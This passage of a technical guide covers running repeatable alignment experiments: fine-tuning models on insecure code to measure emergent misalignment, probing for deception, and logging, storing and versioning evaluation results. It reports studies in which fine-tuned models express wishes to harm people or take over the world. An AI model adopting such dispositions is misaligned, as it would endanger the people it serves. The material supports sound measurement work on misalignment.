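With A trained arms, S seeds and K tests, the script needs A·S training runs and (1 + A·S)·K evaluations, which here means 6 training runs and 21 evaluations. It evaluates the untouched model only once per test because that model has no training seed. Another test would add 7 evaluations and no training, while another seed would add 2 training runs and 6 evaluations.

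The test `writes_insecure_code` checks whether the fine-tuning worked. If the model in the insecure arm still writes secure code, its answers to the broad questions provide no evidence about emergent misalignment.

Eval sets in UK AISI's Inspect can run the tests for one model in parallel. Inspect does not handle the arms and seeds, so the team's own script has to loop over them and pass each trained model to an eval set.

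### Emergent misalignment in thirteen models

Betley and colleagues first described emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when asked unrelated questions. A control trained on secure code did not. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the headline misalignment rate of 20% came from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions they had registered in advance.

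Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the questions with 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, such as deception and power-seeking, so that they could also test base models that don't follow instructions. Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the 720 completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code with two seeds. The table shows the secure model's average score minus the insecure model's for eight of the 12, with differences that were not statistically significant marked "n.s.":

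| Model | Parameters (billions) | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | +3.06 | +4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | +1.34 (n.s.) | +2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | +1.02 | +1.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | +0.11 (n.s.) | +0.35 (n.s.) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | +0.99 (n.s.) | +2.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | +0.33 (n.s.) | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | +0.34 (n.s.) | +1.00 |
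| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | +0.22 (n.s.) | +0.18 (n.s.) |

They counted a model as consistently misaligned only if the difference was significant for both seeds. Two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this criterion. GPT-4o, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, also showed the effect.

The count of two depends heavily on that rule. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had larger differences than Qwen3-235B for both seeds but failed the test because its scores varied more. Llama-3.1-70B missed the threshold on one seed, with p = 0.051. A safer conclusion is that the effect was large in one model, moderate or unstable in four, and absent or very small in the rest.

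Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the effect grew with model size, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 13 models, though they caution that the largest models may be driving this. Still, a small team that had developed part (b) on an 8-billion-parameter model to save money would probably have found nothing, as with the honeypots on small models.

The training data can matter more than model size, however. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned on the same benchmark, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Askin and colleagues also produced misalignment in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with bad advice on medicine, finance and sports. Part of the difference is that the benchmark's sentences about harm and human safety test nearly the same thing that bad medical advice teaches, so a high score after this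 training is weaker evidence that a narrow habit has spread.

To see how far misalignment spreads, Askin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on each of 12 combinations of three topics and four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation), then tested each model on all 12. Misalignment carried over to new topics more easily than to new kinds of request. The broad questions in part (b) should therefore include several kinds of request, in the same proportions for every model. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from the mix of requests rather than the model.

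The base model also influences which questions are affected. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far each test question was from the training prompts in the base model's mid-layer activations. In all twelve settings, the fine-tuned model gave more evil answers to questions closer to the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues similarly used activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict 20–50% of the variation in scores between questions.

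The team could run this measurement with the `activations` request before starting training. If the broad questions are much closer to the coding prompts in the new model than in the old one, a rise in misalignment would be less surprising. But both results compare questions within one model, so they don't show that the distances predict which of two models will become more misaligned.

### Fixed settings or fixed effect

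The team has two ways to make the fine-tunes of an old and a new model comparable. It can hold the settings fixed, with the same data, learning rate and number of steps. Or it can hold the achieved effect fixed by training each model until it has learned the narrow task equally well, for instance until it writes insecure code on 85% of held-out coding prompts. The two can give opposite answers, as in this invented example:

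| Step | Old model: insecure code | Old model: harmful broad answers | New model: insecure code | New model: harmful broad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 0% | 60% | 1% |
| 20 | 45% | 1% | 85% | 5% |
| 30 | 60% | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| 40 | 85% | 5% | 92% | 12% |

At step 40, the new model gives harmful answers more than twice as often as the old one. But when each writes insecure code 85% of the time, both give harmful answers 5% of the time. The new model reaches that point in half as many steps. A team that wants to know how risky a standard fine-tuning job is would compare the models at step 40. To find out whether learning to write insecure code leads to more harmful answers in the new model, it should compare them at points where they write insecure code equally often.

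Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints show how much this matters in practice. Seven combinations of model and seed were misaligned at the end of training. For each, they looked for the last checkpoint without a significant difference from the control and measured how much of the narrow task the model had learned by then:

| Model | Seed | Last checkpoint without misalignment | Narrow task learned |
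|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | Step 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | Step 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | Step 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | Step 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | Step 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | Step 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | Step 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before it became detectably misaligned. A team that stopped every run at 90% would probably have reported no emergent misalignment in those five. DeepSeek-V3.1 with seed 200 had fully learned to write insecure code by step 8, and its alignment score fell only afterwards, eventually by more than 4 points out of 10.

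The learning rate can have a similar effect. Schreiber and Goldstein could not save checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default and kept the base model and data the same. The gap between the secure and insecure models shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its ability to write insecure code. A finding of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o therefore applies to the model and its training recipe together.

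Matching the achieved effect has its own difficulties. Schreiber and Goldstein measured the narrow task as

progress = (initial score − current score) / (initial score − final score)

where the score is for code security and each run supplies its own final score. A model that learned only a little by the end still reaches 100%. This works for timing within one run, but two models at 90% may write insecure code at very different rates. To compare models, the team needs an absolute measure, such as the share of held-out prompts that produce insecure code according to the same grader.

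Training loss is another candidate. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose as training loss fell. When they trained one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, none produced a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower loss. Within one model and dataset, then, loss seems to be a good guide to how much training has affected the model. It is a poor way to compare different models because, like perplexity, it depends on the tokeniser.

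This appears to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein, who found almost no correlation between task progress and their alignment benchmark, but the two results measure progress differently. A model can reach its maximum score on insecure code while its loss continues to fall, and misalignment may develop in that period. This explanation remains a guess because Schreiber and Goldstein also calculated progress from the training loss, but the correlation they report uses the insecure-code score. Financial advice is also closer to the broad questions than code is, which may contribute to the difference.

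A model that passes at an early checkpoint may also have hidden problems. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as an instruction to be evil. Early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52–53% and well above the control's 21–27%. Under the "evil" prompt, early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, much closer to its control's 36% than to the fully trained model's 74%.

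A standing experiment works best if the team fixes the settings, saves an adapter every few steps, and runs both the narrow and the broad test on each adapter. A single run then gives a full curve of misalignment against insecure code, from which the team can read off either comparison. Eight adapters from each of six training runs make 48 fine-tuned models to test, so the team may want to use a subset of the broad questions for the intermediate adapters.

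The learning rate needs an exception, because a rate that suits an 8-billion-parameter model may barely change a much larger one or make its training unstable. The team can try a few rates on each new model and choose one by a rule stated in the task, such as the lowest rate that produces insecure code on 85% of held-out prompts by the last step. It should choose the rate before looking at the broad questions. If no rate reaches the target, the result for that model is "target not reached", not a misalignment rate of zero.

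### Where a harness's assumptions fail

Harnesses are built for requests that take seconds, do not affect each other and can be resent if they fail, but a training run has none of these properties.

The most obvious difference is that training takes more compute than evaluation. With 12 open models, two trained arms and two seeds, Schreiber and Goldstein's design requires 48 training runs for a single dataset. After fixing a bug in a scorer, a team can rerun a whole text benchmark, but it shouldn't have to retrain anything. The training stage should therefore check whether a finished adapter already exists for the exact specification and, if so, return it.

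A harness that scores 720 completions from one fine-tuned model also computes its error bars as if the completions were 720 independent data points. Those error bars show how precisely the test measured that model, but they don't show how different the next model would be if the team trained again with another seed. For a claim about the recipe, each training run is one data point, so two seeds give two. The results for Llama-3.1-70B, +0.99 and +2.06, give some idea of how far apart those can be.

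Retrying is also riskier in training than in evaluation. When a hosted model doesn't answer, the harness sends the request again, and at worst the team pays twice for a similar reply. If a training script loses its connection and submits the job again, the team may end up with two finished models from the same specification. They can differ even with the same seed, because GPU calculations are not always exactly repeatable. Someone then has to choose between them, possibly after seeing the scores. The team can avoid this choice by always using the first run to finish and keeping a record of any others.

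A failed run can also leave behind a model that looks finished. If a job crashes at step 32 of 43, its folder contains a valid adapter from step 30, and a harness will test it without raising an error. Resuming the run properly requires the weights, the optimiser state and the position in the data. For short runs, it is easier to start again. In either case, the training stage should write a completion record only after the last step, and the test stage should reject any final model without one.

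Hosted services add their own job states. OpenAI (2025) reported in September that a fault in the finalising step had delayed the completion of new fine-tuning jobs. Models that customers had already fine-tuned worked normally. A script that treated a long wait as a failure would have resubmitted the delayed jobs.

### Local libraries and hosted services

A team that trains on its own machines, with a library such as LlamaFactory, controls the whole specification. It can save any checkpoint, read the fine-tuned model's activations, and keep the files for as long as it likes. But it must supply the GPUs and keep the software working for each new architecture.

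Users of OpenAI's fine-tuning service need no hardware of their own. Schreiber and Goldstein, who used it for GPT-4o, report that it returned only the final model, did not let them choose the optimiser, and gave too little information during training to show when misalignment began. They tried to find that point by splitting the data into pieces and fine-tuning on one after another, but small pieces produced no measurable change and large ones skipped past it.

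OpenAI is also closing the service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the service lost the ability to start jobs there on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will lose it by January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned models will keep running only until OpenAI retires their base models. A new team therefore can't repeat the original GPT-4o experiment through this service, however well it is documented, which is a strong reason to use open weights for a standing experiment.

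Tinker, a hosted service from Thinking Machines, is a compromise in which the company supplies the GPUs and the user writes the training loop for an open model. The user can save the weights at any point, query them immediately and, according to the Tinker cookbook's project page, download them. Downloaded weights can go into vLLM-Lens, so the team could also run the probe from part (a) on the fine-tuned models.

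### Pipelines that already join the two stages

The Tinker cookbook, a collection of training scripts, comes with a connection to Inspect. In Thinking Machines' *Evaluations*, one command runs Inspect tasks on a saved checkpoint:

```
python -m tinker_cookbook.eval.run_inspect_evals \
    model_path=tinker://OUR_RUN/sampler_weights/final \
    model_name=MODEL_NAME \
    tasks=our_team/broad_questions \
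    renderer_name=RENDERER_NAME
```

The renderer turns a conversation into tokens, so it does the job of the chat template. The user types the renderer's name at test time, and a name that differs from the one used in training would cause the mismatch described earlier. A script that copies the name from the training specification removes that risk.

The cookbook can also run tests during training. Its training configuration accepts two lists of evaluators, one for tests that run often and one for tests that take more compute and run less often. For part (b), the test for insecure code could go in the first list and the broad questions in the second.

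Thinking Machines' *Benchmarks Guide* shows how to run the same benchmarks on a base model, a checkpoint from step 500 and the final model. If a test is interrupted, the program identifies finished examples by a hash of their content and skips them. This is safe for tests because the answers don't depend on each other, whereas each step of a training run depends on the one before it.

The guide also warns that the default score counts cut-off answers and errors as wrong. In its example, a model scores 81.7% by that rule and 95.6% on completed answers only. Fine-tuning can make a model ramble until it reaches the length limit, so the team should report the number of cut-off answers for each arm.

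AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a similar connection. Its container runs Inspect on models from several kinds of training and on checkpoints saved partway through. In AWS's *sagemaker.train.evaluate.inspect ai evaluator*, the user passes the training job itself to the evaluator in place of a model name:

```python
trainer = SFTTrainer(model="llama3-2-1b-instruct", ...)
trainer.train(training_dataset="s3://bucket/data.jsonl")

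evaluator = InspectAIEvaluator(model=trainer, ...)
```

This is close to the design at the start of this section, where each stage passes its output directly to the next. Nobody has to copy a file path by hand and risk picking the wrong checkpoint, either.

There is some evidence that automated pipelines go wrong at this handoff. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an AI agent repeatedly trains small language models to improve them. The agent must train with LlamaFactory and export each result to a folder called `final_model/`, from which the test stage loads it. When the researchers removed the training rules, the failure rate for training actions hardly changed, but the rate for evaluation actions rose from 7.6% to 12.0%. They suggest that without the rules, the agent saved models in inconsistent places and later commands couldn't find the right one.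 Removing the rules for logging and planning raised the evaluation failure rate to 19.6%.

These figures come from an agent working on one 4-billion-parameter model, and a fixed script would make fewer such mistakes. A team could still borrow the export rule and the single training library, but it should not copy how the agent chose its starting checkpoints. Over all its runs, the agent continued from an earlier fine-tuned checkpoint 322 times and went back to the base model only 133 times, which makes sense when trying to raise a score within ten hours. In a standing experiment, every arm has to start from the untouched base model, because otherwise the result also reflects the team's earlier training.

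## Logging what a run produced

With three seeds and three tests, part (b) of the running example produces 6 trained models and 21 sets of test results for each new base model. If the team keeps only the average scores, it has to repeat the tests whenever someone finds a bug in the grader or wants to know why a score fell. All three harnesses can save enough to avoid this for text outputs, but they need additions to handle activations and training runs.

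### What each harness saves

Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for all three log formats, so their paper describes the files in detail. A sample is one test item, such as a broad question and the model's answer.

| | Inspect | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | One log file per task | One folder of JSON files per run | One results file, plus optional files of samples |
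| Settings | `eval` and `plan` | `run_spec.json` | `config` and `configs` |
| Prompts and outputs | `samples` | `scenario_state.json` | `samples_<task>_*.jsonl` |
| Score of each sample | `samples` | `per_instance_stats.json` | `samples_<task>_*.jsonl` |
| Average scores | `results` | `stats.json` | `results` |

Inspect's log is the most detailed. For each sample it contains the input, the whole conversation, the output, the correct answer and the scores. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* also lists the events that occurred during the sample, any errors, and any limit that stopped the sample. The top of the log has the run's settings, package versions, the commit (saved version) of the task's code, and a flag for uncommitted changes. Without the flag, a reader could check out the commit and wrongly assume it was the code that ran.

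HELM writes specifications and data to disk but not code, according to its documentation page *evaluation run lifecycle*. A run folder therefore contains a metric's name and settings but not the code that computed it.

Specifications take up little space. Stanford NLP hosts the files for HELM's release 1.0.0, where `run_specs.json` is 11 MB and `runs.json` is 260 MB.

lm-evaluation-harness always reports averages, but it writes the prompts and replies to disk only if the user turns on sample logging. A standing experiment should always turn it on. The samples file contains both the raw responses and the filtered ones, so a researcher can check whether a filter extracted the wrong letter. It also has hashes of the question, the prompt and the correct answer.

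Logs of agents can grow very large because each call to the model resends the whole conversation. If every turn adds one message, a log that stores the full input of N calls contains

1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2

messages, or 5,050 for a run of 100 turns. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect has stored repeated messages only once since version 0.3.206. Together with better compression, this made the logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller.

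### Rescoring old outputs

Scorers have bugs. UK AISI's *Changelog* reports that version 0.3.277 of Inspect, from October 2026, fixed two built-in scorers. They had given full marks whenever normalisation, which removes details such as punctuation, reduced the correct answer to an empty string. A team that had saved the model's outputs could correct the affected scores without running the model again.

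UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* shows how to apply a new scorer to a saved log:

```
inspect score logs/broad_questions.eval \
    --scorer fixed_grader.py --action append
```

When Inspect rescores a log, `append` keeps the old scores next to the new ones, while `overwrite` replaces them. By default, Inspect writes the result to a new file and leaves the original unchanged. Appending is better for a standing experiment because the team can then see how much of a change in the results came from the grader.

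Rescoring could also fix the self-grading problem described earlier, because the team can apply one fixed grader to both models' saved answers. If the team had tested 48 fine-tuned models on Schreiber and Goldstein's 720 completions, rescoring would avoid regenerating 34,560 answers. The team can also apply several graders to the same log and measure how often they disagree.

Saved transcripts can also help answer questions that nobody had thought of when the tests were run. A team with transcripts from GLM-5, GLM 5.1 and GLM-5.3 on the same tests could write a scorer for the reasoning about future training that Højmark and Newman noticed and apply it to all three models, but only if the backend kept the reasoning text.

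A new scorer can use only the data that the run saved. For the earlier question about glucose, the log-probabilities of the four full answers are enough to compute both `acc` and `acc_norm`, but the team would have to run the model again to see what it would have written if asked for a letter.

### Missing scores are not zeros

A scorer can also fail to produce a result, for instance when a grading model refuses to read a harmful answer. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a scorer can return a verdict, raise an error that Inspect records with the sample, or return `Score.unscored()` when it cannot reach a verdict. Inspect counts scored and unscored samples separately.

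Suppose the grader in part (b) judges 90 of 100 answers, finds 9 of them harmful, and fails on the other 10. The harmful rate is 10% of the judged answers. Over all 100 answers, the rate is 9% if the 10 unjudged answers were harmless, but 19% if the grader failed because they were harmful. Readers can work out this range only if the log records how many answers the grader judged, how many it found harmful, and how many it failed on.

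The probe in part (a) needs the same care because its score can become NaN ("not a number") if an activation overflows. Every comparison with NaN is false, so the `auroc` function would count a deceptive transcript with that score as missed. The scorer should check for NaN and return `Score.unscored()`.

### Reading single failures

An Inspect log can be several gigabytes, but a researcher doesn't need to load all of it. UK AISI describes functions that read only the header, only a short summary of each sample, or one complete sample. This code finds the deceptive transcripts that the probe rated as honest and loads only those:

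```python
missed = []
for s in read_eval_log_sample_summaries(log_file):
    p = s.scores["deception_probe"].value
    if s.target == "deceptive" and p < 0.1:
        missed.append(read_eval_log_sample(log_file, s.id, s.epoch))
```

Reading the transcripts might show that the answers were cut off, that the labels were wrong, or that the missed transcripts all involve one kind of lie. Each problem would need a different fix, and the AUROC would not show which one had occurred. Inspect also has a browser-based viewer for conversations and scoring decisions, described in UK AISI's *Log Viewer*.

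Logs can be wrong. According to UK AISI, Inspect version 0.3.284 fixed a bug that changed logged inputs and outputs when an agent later edited a message in place. A message in an older log may therefore differ from the one the model received. By default, Inspect also saves the raw request and response for the first few calls to each model, which researchers can check against the transcript.

### Resuming a broken run

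If a run stops halfway, Inspect can retry it and reuse the samples that finished. It writes a new log and leaves the old one in place. It matches old samples with new ones by ID. If the dataset has no IDs, Inspect numbers the samples in order, so if the order changes between attempts, some questions could appear in the results twice and others not at all. Inspect detects shuffling by its own `shuffle()` method, but not by other code, so the team should give every broad question and transcript a permanent ID.

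After a crash, the log file may lack finished samples that Inspect had not yet written to it. UK AISI describes a recovery function that combines the log with a temporary database of recent samples. By default, the function marks interrupted samples for a rerun.

Dropping or retrying failed runs can bias an alignment test. Suppose misbehaving in a honeypot takes more steps than behaving well, and long runs are more likely to time out. Dropping the timeouts would make the model look safer than it is. Retrying them would give the model another chance to behave well, which would also lower the measured rate of misbehavior. Inspect keeps the errors it retried, so a team can compare how often they occur in different models.

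### A shared format

Results from different harnesses have to be converted before anyone can compare them. Every Eval Ever, the format that Batzner and colleagues published in June 2026, stores each run as one JSON file with five blocks:

- **Source:** who produced the result, and whether that was the model's developer, a third party or the person submitting the record.
- **Model:** the model's name and how the evaluator ran it, either on a hosted platform or with a local engine such as vLLM.
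- **Configuration:** settings such as the temperature, the length limit and the stop strings.
- **Results:** one entry per metric, with its range and whether lower values are better.
- **Samples:** an optional second file with the prompts, outputs and scores of individual samples.

Each run gets a random ID, because two runs with the same known settings may still differ in settings that nobody recorded. Records do not change once the project has accepted them. To correct one, a contributor adds a new record, and the project marks the old one as superseded. A team could use the same rule for its own results so that a published score always links to the data behind it.

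The converters have to fill gaps and interpret formats, which can introduce errors. When an lm-evaluation-harness sample has no numeric score, the converter scores it 0 and marks it incorrect, which is the mistake that Inspect's third outcome prevents. For multiple-choice questions, the converter records the option with the highest log-probability as the model's answer but copies the score from the harness. In the glucose example with `acc_norm`, the record would show the wrong answer, C, with a score of 1. The team should therefore keep the original logs after converting them.

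### Partial records and what is missing

Batzner and colleagues require only a few fields and leave the rest optional, because most existing results are incomplete and rerunning the tests would be expensive. They estimate that reproducing the roughly 230,000 results in their collection would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model and a grader. It would cost about $4,000 with the cheapest model and no grader, though they consider that unrealistic.

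The drawback is that a record can be valid and still not contain enough information for a fair comparison. The collection covers 31 reporting formats, and Batzner and colleagues give the average share of rows that contain each field, with every format weighted equally:

| Field | Share of rows |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source address | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples | 30% |
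| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum tokens | 23% |

The inference platform is the service that ran the model. It is unknown or absent in 98% of all rows, compared with 27% under equal weighting. The figures differ so much because alphaXiv, a site that covers research papers, supplied 71% of the runs, and tables in papers rarely name a platform. The 98% therefore describes published results in general, while the 27% is a better guide to how the typical format handles the field. Both may overstate the problem somewhat, since a record of a local run should name the engine and leave the platform blank.

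Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026, *Evaluation Cards*) built a reporting tool on the same collection, so their results are not independent evidence. They found that 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the settings needed for a minimal reproduction. For results reported by both a developer and a third party, the developers had filled in none of these fields and the third parties had filled in 16.6%. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half the cases. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether the model or the test caused such a difference.

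Accepting partial records makes sense when collecting other people's results, but for its own runs, a team should set the program to not start if a required setting is blank. Looking up the engine's version takes a second during the run but may be impossible a year later.

The format has no dedicated place for a probe's layer or hook point. A probe score fits in the results block as a number between 0 and 1, and the team can put the rest in the free-form field `additional_details`.

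### When the outputs are tensors

A tensor is an array of numbers, such as the activations for every token of a transcript. The space that activations take up is

bytes = tokens × layers × width × bytes per number

Goodfire's activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens took up about 33 TB after compression. The company doesn't give the width of the residual stream or the numerical precision. Assuming a width of 7,168 and 2 bytes per number, each token needs 14,336 bytes, and 3 billion tokens need about 43 TB before compression. Under those assumptions, compression saved only about a quarter of the space.

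The deception probe is much smaller. For the 371 samples in the vLLM-Lens tests, assuming 300 tokens each and a model with the same width and 61 layers, the sizes are:

| What the team stores | One layer | All 61 layers |
|---|---|---|
| A vector for every token | 1.6 GB | 97 GB |
| One averaged vector per sample | 5.3 MB | 324 MB |
| One probe score per token, at 4 bytes | 0.4 MB | 27 MB |

The token IDs for all 371 samples take up another 0.4 MB.

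These tensors should not go into the harness's log. As text in a JSON file, a number such as −0.0123456 takes about 11 characters instead of 2 bytes, so the 1.6 GB would become almost 9 GB before compression. Every Eval Ever handles large data well by putting samples in a separate file and recording that file's path, checksum and number of rows in the main one. The team can do the same with the tensors.

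For agents, the team can also avoid storing duplicate activations by capturing only the new tokens at each turn. If each of 100 turns adds 300 tokens, this takes 30,000 vectors, or 430 MB per layer, while capturing the whole conversation at every turn takes about 1.5 million vectors, or 22 GB per layer. Capturing only the new tokens loses no information, because a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. The exception is when the chat template removes old reasoning from later turns, since this changes the earlier tokens.

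### Store, summarise or recompute

Storage is cheaper than running the model again if

p · S · m < k · R

where p is the price of storing one gigabyte for a month, S is the size in gigabytes, m is the number of months, k is the number of times the team will need the activations again, and R is the cost of recomputing them once. Assume that storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month and a GPU costs $2 per hour:

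| Activations | Storage per month | One recomputation | Months of storage for the same price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's 3 billion tokens, one layer | $660 | $950 | 1.4 |
| 371 samples, every token, 61 layers | $1.95 | $2.40 | 1.2 |
| 371 samples, every token, one layer | $0.03 | $2.40 | 74 |
| 371 samples, averaged vectors, 61 layers | under $0.01 | $2.40 | over 300 |

The recomputation costs come from the speeds given earlier for Goodfire's pipeline and for vLLM-Lens on Kimi K2.5, which ran on 16 GPUs. The team would also have to find 16 free GPUs and load a trillion-parameter model, so the real cost would be higher than $2.40.

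At these prices, a sensible rule has three parts.

Every run should store what the team needs to recompute the activations, including the token IDs, hashes of the weights and any adapter, and the capture settings. The text alone is not enough, because tokenising it again may produce different tokens. If the run used steering, it should also store the vector, its scale and the positions where it was applied.

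**Store summaries by default.** For part (a), that means one averaged vector per sample at every layer, plus the probe's score for each token. With the averaged vectors, the team can refit the probe, change the penalty λ or choose another layer without running the model. If h_t is the activation at token t and the answer has n tokens,

w · ( (1/n) · Σ h_t ) + b = (1/n) · Σ ( w · h_t + b )

so the averaged vector gives the average token score for any probe, measured before σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. It does not give the highest token score, which may be better at detecting a single lie in a long answer. That is why the team should also save the score of every token, though those scores are only valid for the probe that produced them.

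The team can also store separate averages for the system prompt, the user's message, the reasoning and the answer, with the number of tokens in each. It can later combine them as Σ n_k · h̄_k / Σ n_k, where h̄_k is the average over part k and n_k is its token count. Storing the averages separately also lets the team test whether the reasoning contains more information about deception than the answer.

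**Storing every token's activation vector makes sense in only two cases.** The first is when the team will read the data many times within a few weeks, as in training a sparse autoencoder, and can then delete it. The second is when the team can't produce the activations again, for example because its access to the model is temporary. Permanently keeping the full vectors for a handful of transcripts is also useful for checking recomputed activations.

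### What to record with every tensor

An array of 371 by 7,168 numbers gives no indication of where it came from. Goodfire labels each sequence's activations with a sequence ID, token offsets and chunk indices, so that later programs can reassemble transcripts that the engine had split up. That is enough to locate a vector within one run, but a standing experiment also has to compare vectors between runs. The record in the log could look like this:

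```yaml
file: probe_activations.safetensors
checksum: 5be19c...
rows: 371
sample_ids: transcript_ids.json
token_offsets: answer_spans.json
reduction: mean_over_answer
layer: 40
hook_point: residual_stream_after_layer
model_precision: 8-bit
saved_precision: float32
weights_hash: 9f2c41...
adapter_hash: none
steering: none
software: {vllm: ..., vllm_lens: ..., torch: ...}
```

- **Sample ID:** without it, the team can't match a vector with its label. Row numbers are not safe, because an engine may finish requests in a different order from the one in which it received them.
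- **Token offset:** the first and last positions show whether the average covers the answer or also includes template markers. They should count from the start of the whole sequence, not from the start of a chunk.
- **Layer and hook point:** the layer number alone is ambiguous, because backends number layers differently.
- **Precision:** there are two values to record. Rounding the model's weights to 8 bits changes the activations themselves, while the saved precision affects only the copy. The common 2-byte format float16 cannot hold numbers above 65,504, so a sum over a long transcript can overflow. The averaged vectors are so small that the team can save them at 4 bytes per number.
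- **Software versions:** if the team later discovers a silent bug like the one that followed Transformers 4.54, it can search for every affected file.

### What a training run should log

The training specification from the previous section describes the intended run, so the log has to record what actually happened. No harness has a format for logging training runs, but several features of Inspect's log carry over.

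- **Final settings:** the complete specification after the program has filled in all defaults, with the code's commit, a copy of any uncommitted changes, package versions, and the type and number of GPUs.
- **Changes during the run:** Inspect records who changed a setting, when and why, and can compute the settings that applied in the end. If someone halves the learning rate at step 20, the original specification no longer describes the training run.
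- **Each step:** the loss, the learning rate, the size of the gradient, the number of tokens that counted towards the loss, and the IDs of the examples in the batch. If the loss jumps at step 31, the IDs show which examples the model saw just before.
- **The first few examples as tokens:** the exact token IDs, with a mark on each token that counted towards the loss. This is the equivalent of Inspect saving the first few raw requests, and it would reveal a wrong chat template or a mask that included the user's turns.
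- **Checkpoints:** the step, path and hash of each one, and the test results for each saved adapter.
- **Interruptions:** crashes, restarts and the step from which the run resumed, followed by the completion record when the last step has finished.

The text of this log would take up less than a few megabytes for 43 steps and 5,400 examples. The adapters are larger. A rank-32 adapter for seven 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 64 layers has about 117 million numbers, or 235 MB at 2 bytes each. The 48 adapters from the earlier plan would take up about 11 GB and cost around 23 cents a month to store at the price assumed above, so the team should keep them all.

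## Versioning tasks, software and models

The logs show what the team ran on one model. Before comparing them with logs from the next model, the team has to know whether the experiment itself changed. All three harnesses use version numbers for this, but the numbers cover different things, and none covers everything that can change a score.

### How the harnesses number their tasks

In lm-evaluation-harness, the version is a field in the task file:

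```yaml
metadata:
  version: 1.0
```

LM Evaluation Harness' *Your First Task* says contributors should raise a task's version number with every breaking change and add an entry to its changelog. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* is stricter and says to raise the number whenever a change affects scoring. The stricter rule is better for a standing experiment, because correcting a typo in a prompt breaks nothing but can still change scores. If a published result includes the task's version, other researchers can install that version and expect similar scores, though the paper still advises them to rerun older models themselves.

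HELM versions its Python package separately from its published results, which come out as dated leaderboard releases. In Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*, a copy of the project's release notes, versions 1.2.0, 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 of the MMLU leaderboard each added results for more models. A higher leaderboard version can therefore mean more results on an unchanged test. Changes to the tests appear under the package version. For example, package version 0.5.4 corrected the prompt of BANKING77, a test on customers' banking questions. Users also give each batch of runs a suite name, but this only groups the runs and does not identify the code that produced them.

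Inspect has its own package version, and most of its ready-made tests are in a separate package called Inspect Evals, which the London nonprofit Generality Labs maintains. The package has more than 200 tasks, each with a version such as 3-A. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* explains the two parts:

- The number goes up when results may no longer be comparable, for example after a change to the scoring, the dataset, the prompt or a time limit.
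- The letter moves forward when the way users call the task changes, for example when a parameter gets a new name.

Neither part ever goes back, so 1-C can become 2-C but not 2-A. The letter is useful because a team can tidy its code without casting doubt on old results. Applied to the running example, the scheme would work like this:

| Change | Version before | Version after |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the probe's `layer` parameter | 1-A | 1-B |
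| Correct three wrong labels in the transcripts | 1-B | 2-B |
| Raise the length limit on answers to the broad questions | 2-B | 3-B |
| Upgrade vLLM | 3-B | 3-B |

### What the numbers leave out

The last row shows the main weakness of task versions. They cover only the task's own files, but a score also depends on the harness, the data it downloads and the libraries it uses.

Suppose the team uses Hugging Face Transformers to run the same HELM test on the same chat model in three consecutive HELM releases. Version 0.5.5 sends the model plain text with no chat template. Version 0.5.6 applies the template but omits the marker that opens the model's turn, and version 0.5.7 adds that marker. The model receives three different inputs, even though the test and model names stay the same.

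Version 0.5.7 also changed which backend HELM uses when several are available and the user names only the model. HELM now takes the last one in its configuration file instead of the first.

lm-evaluation-harness has similar cases. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026), in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, list a fix in version 0.4.12 that stops the harness from passing a task's stop strings to vLLM for reasoning models. Another fix concerns a function that was meant to return the median but returned an arbitrary value. Both are changes to shared code, so a task's own version could stay the same while its scores moved. Version 0.5 goes further, since LM Evaluation Harness' *Migration Guide* describes a new scoring pipeline for the whole harness.

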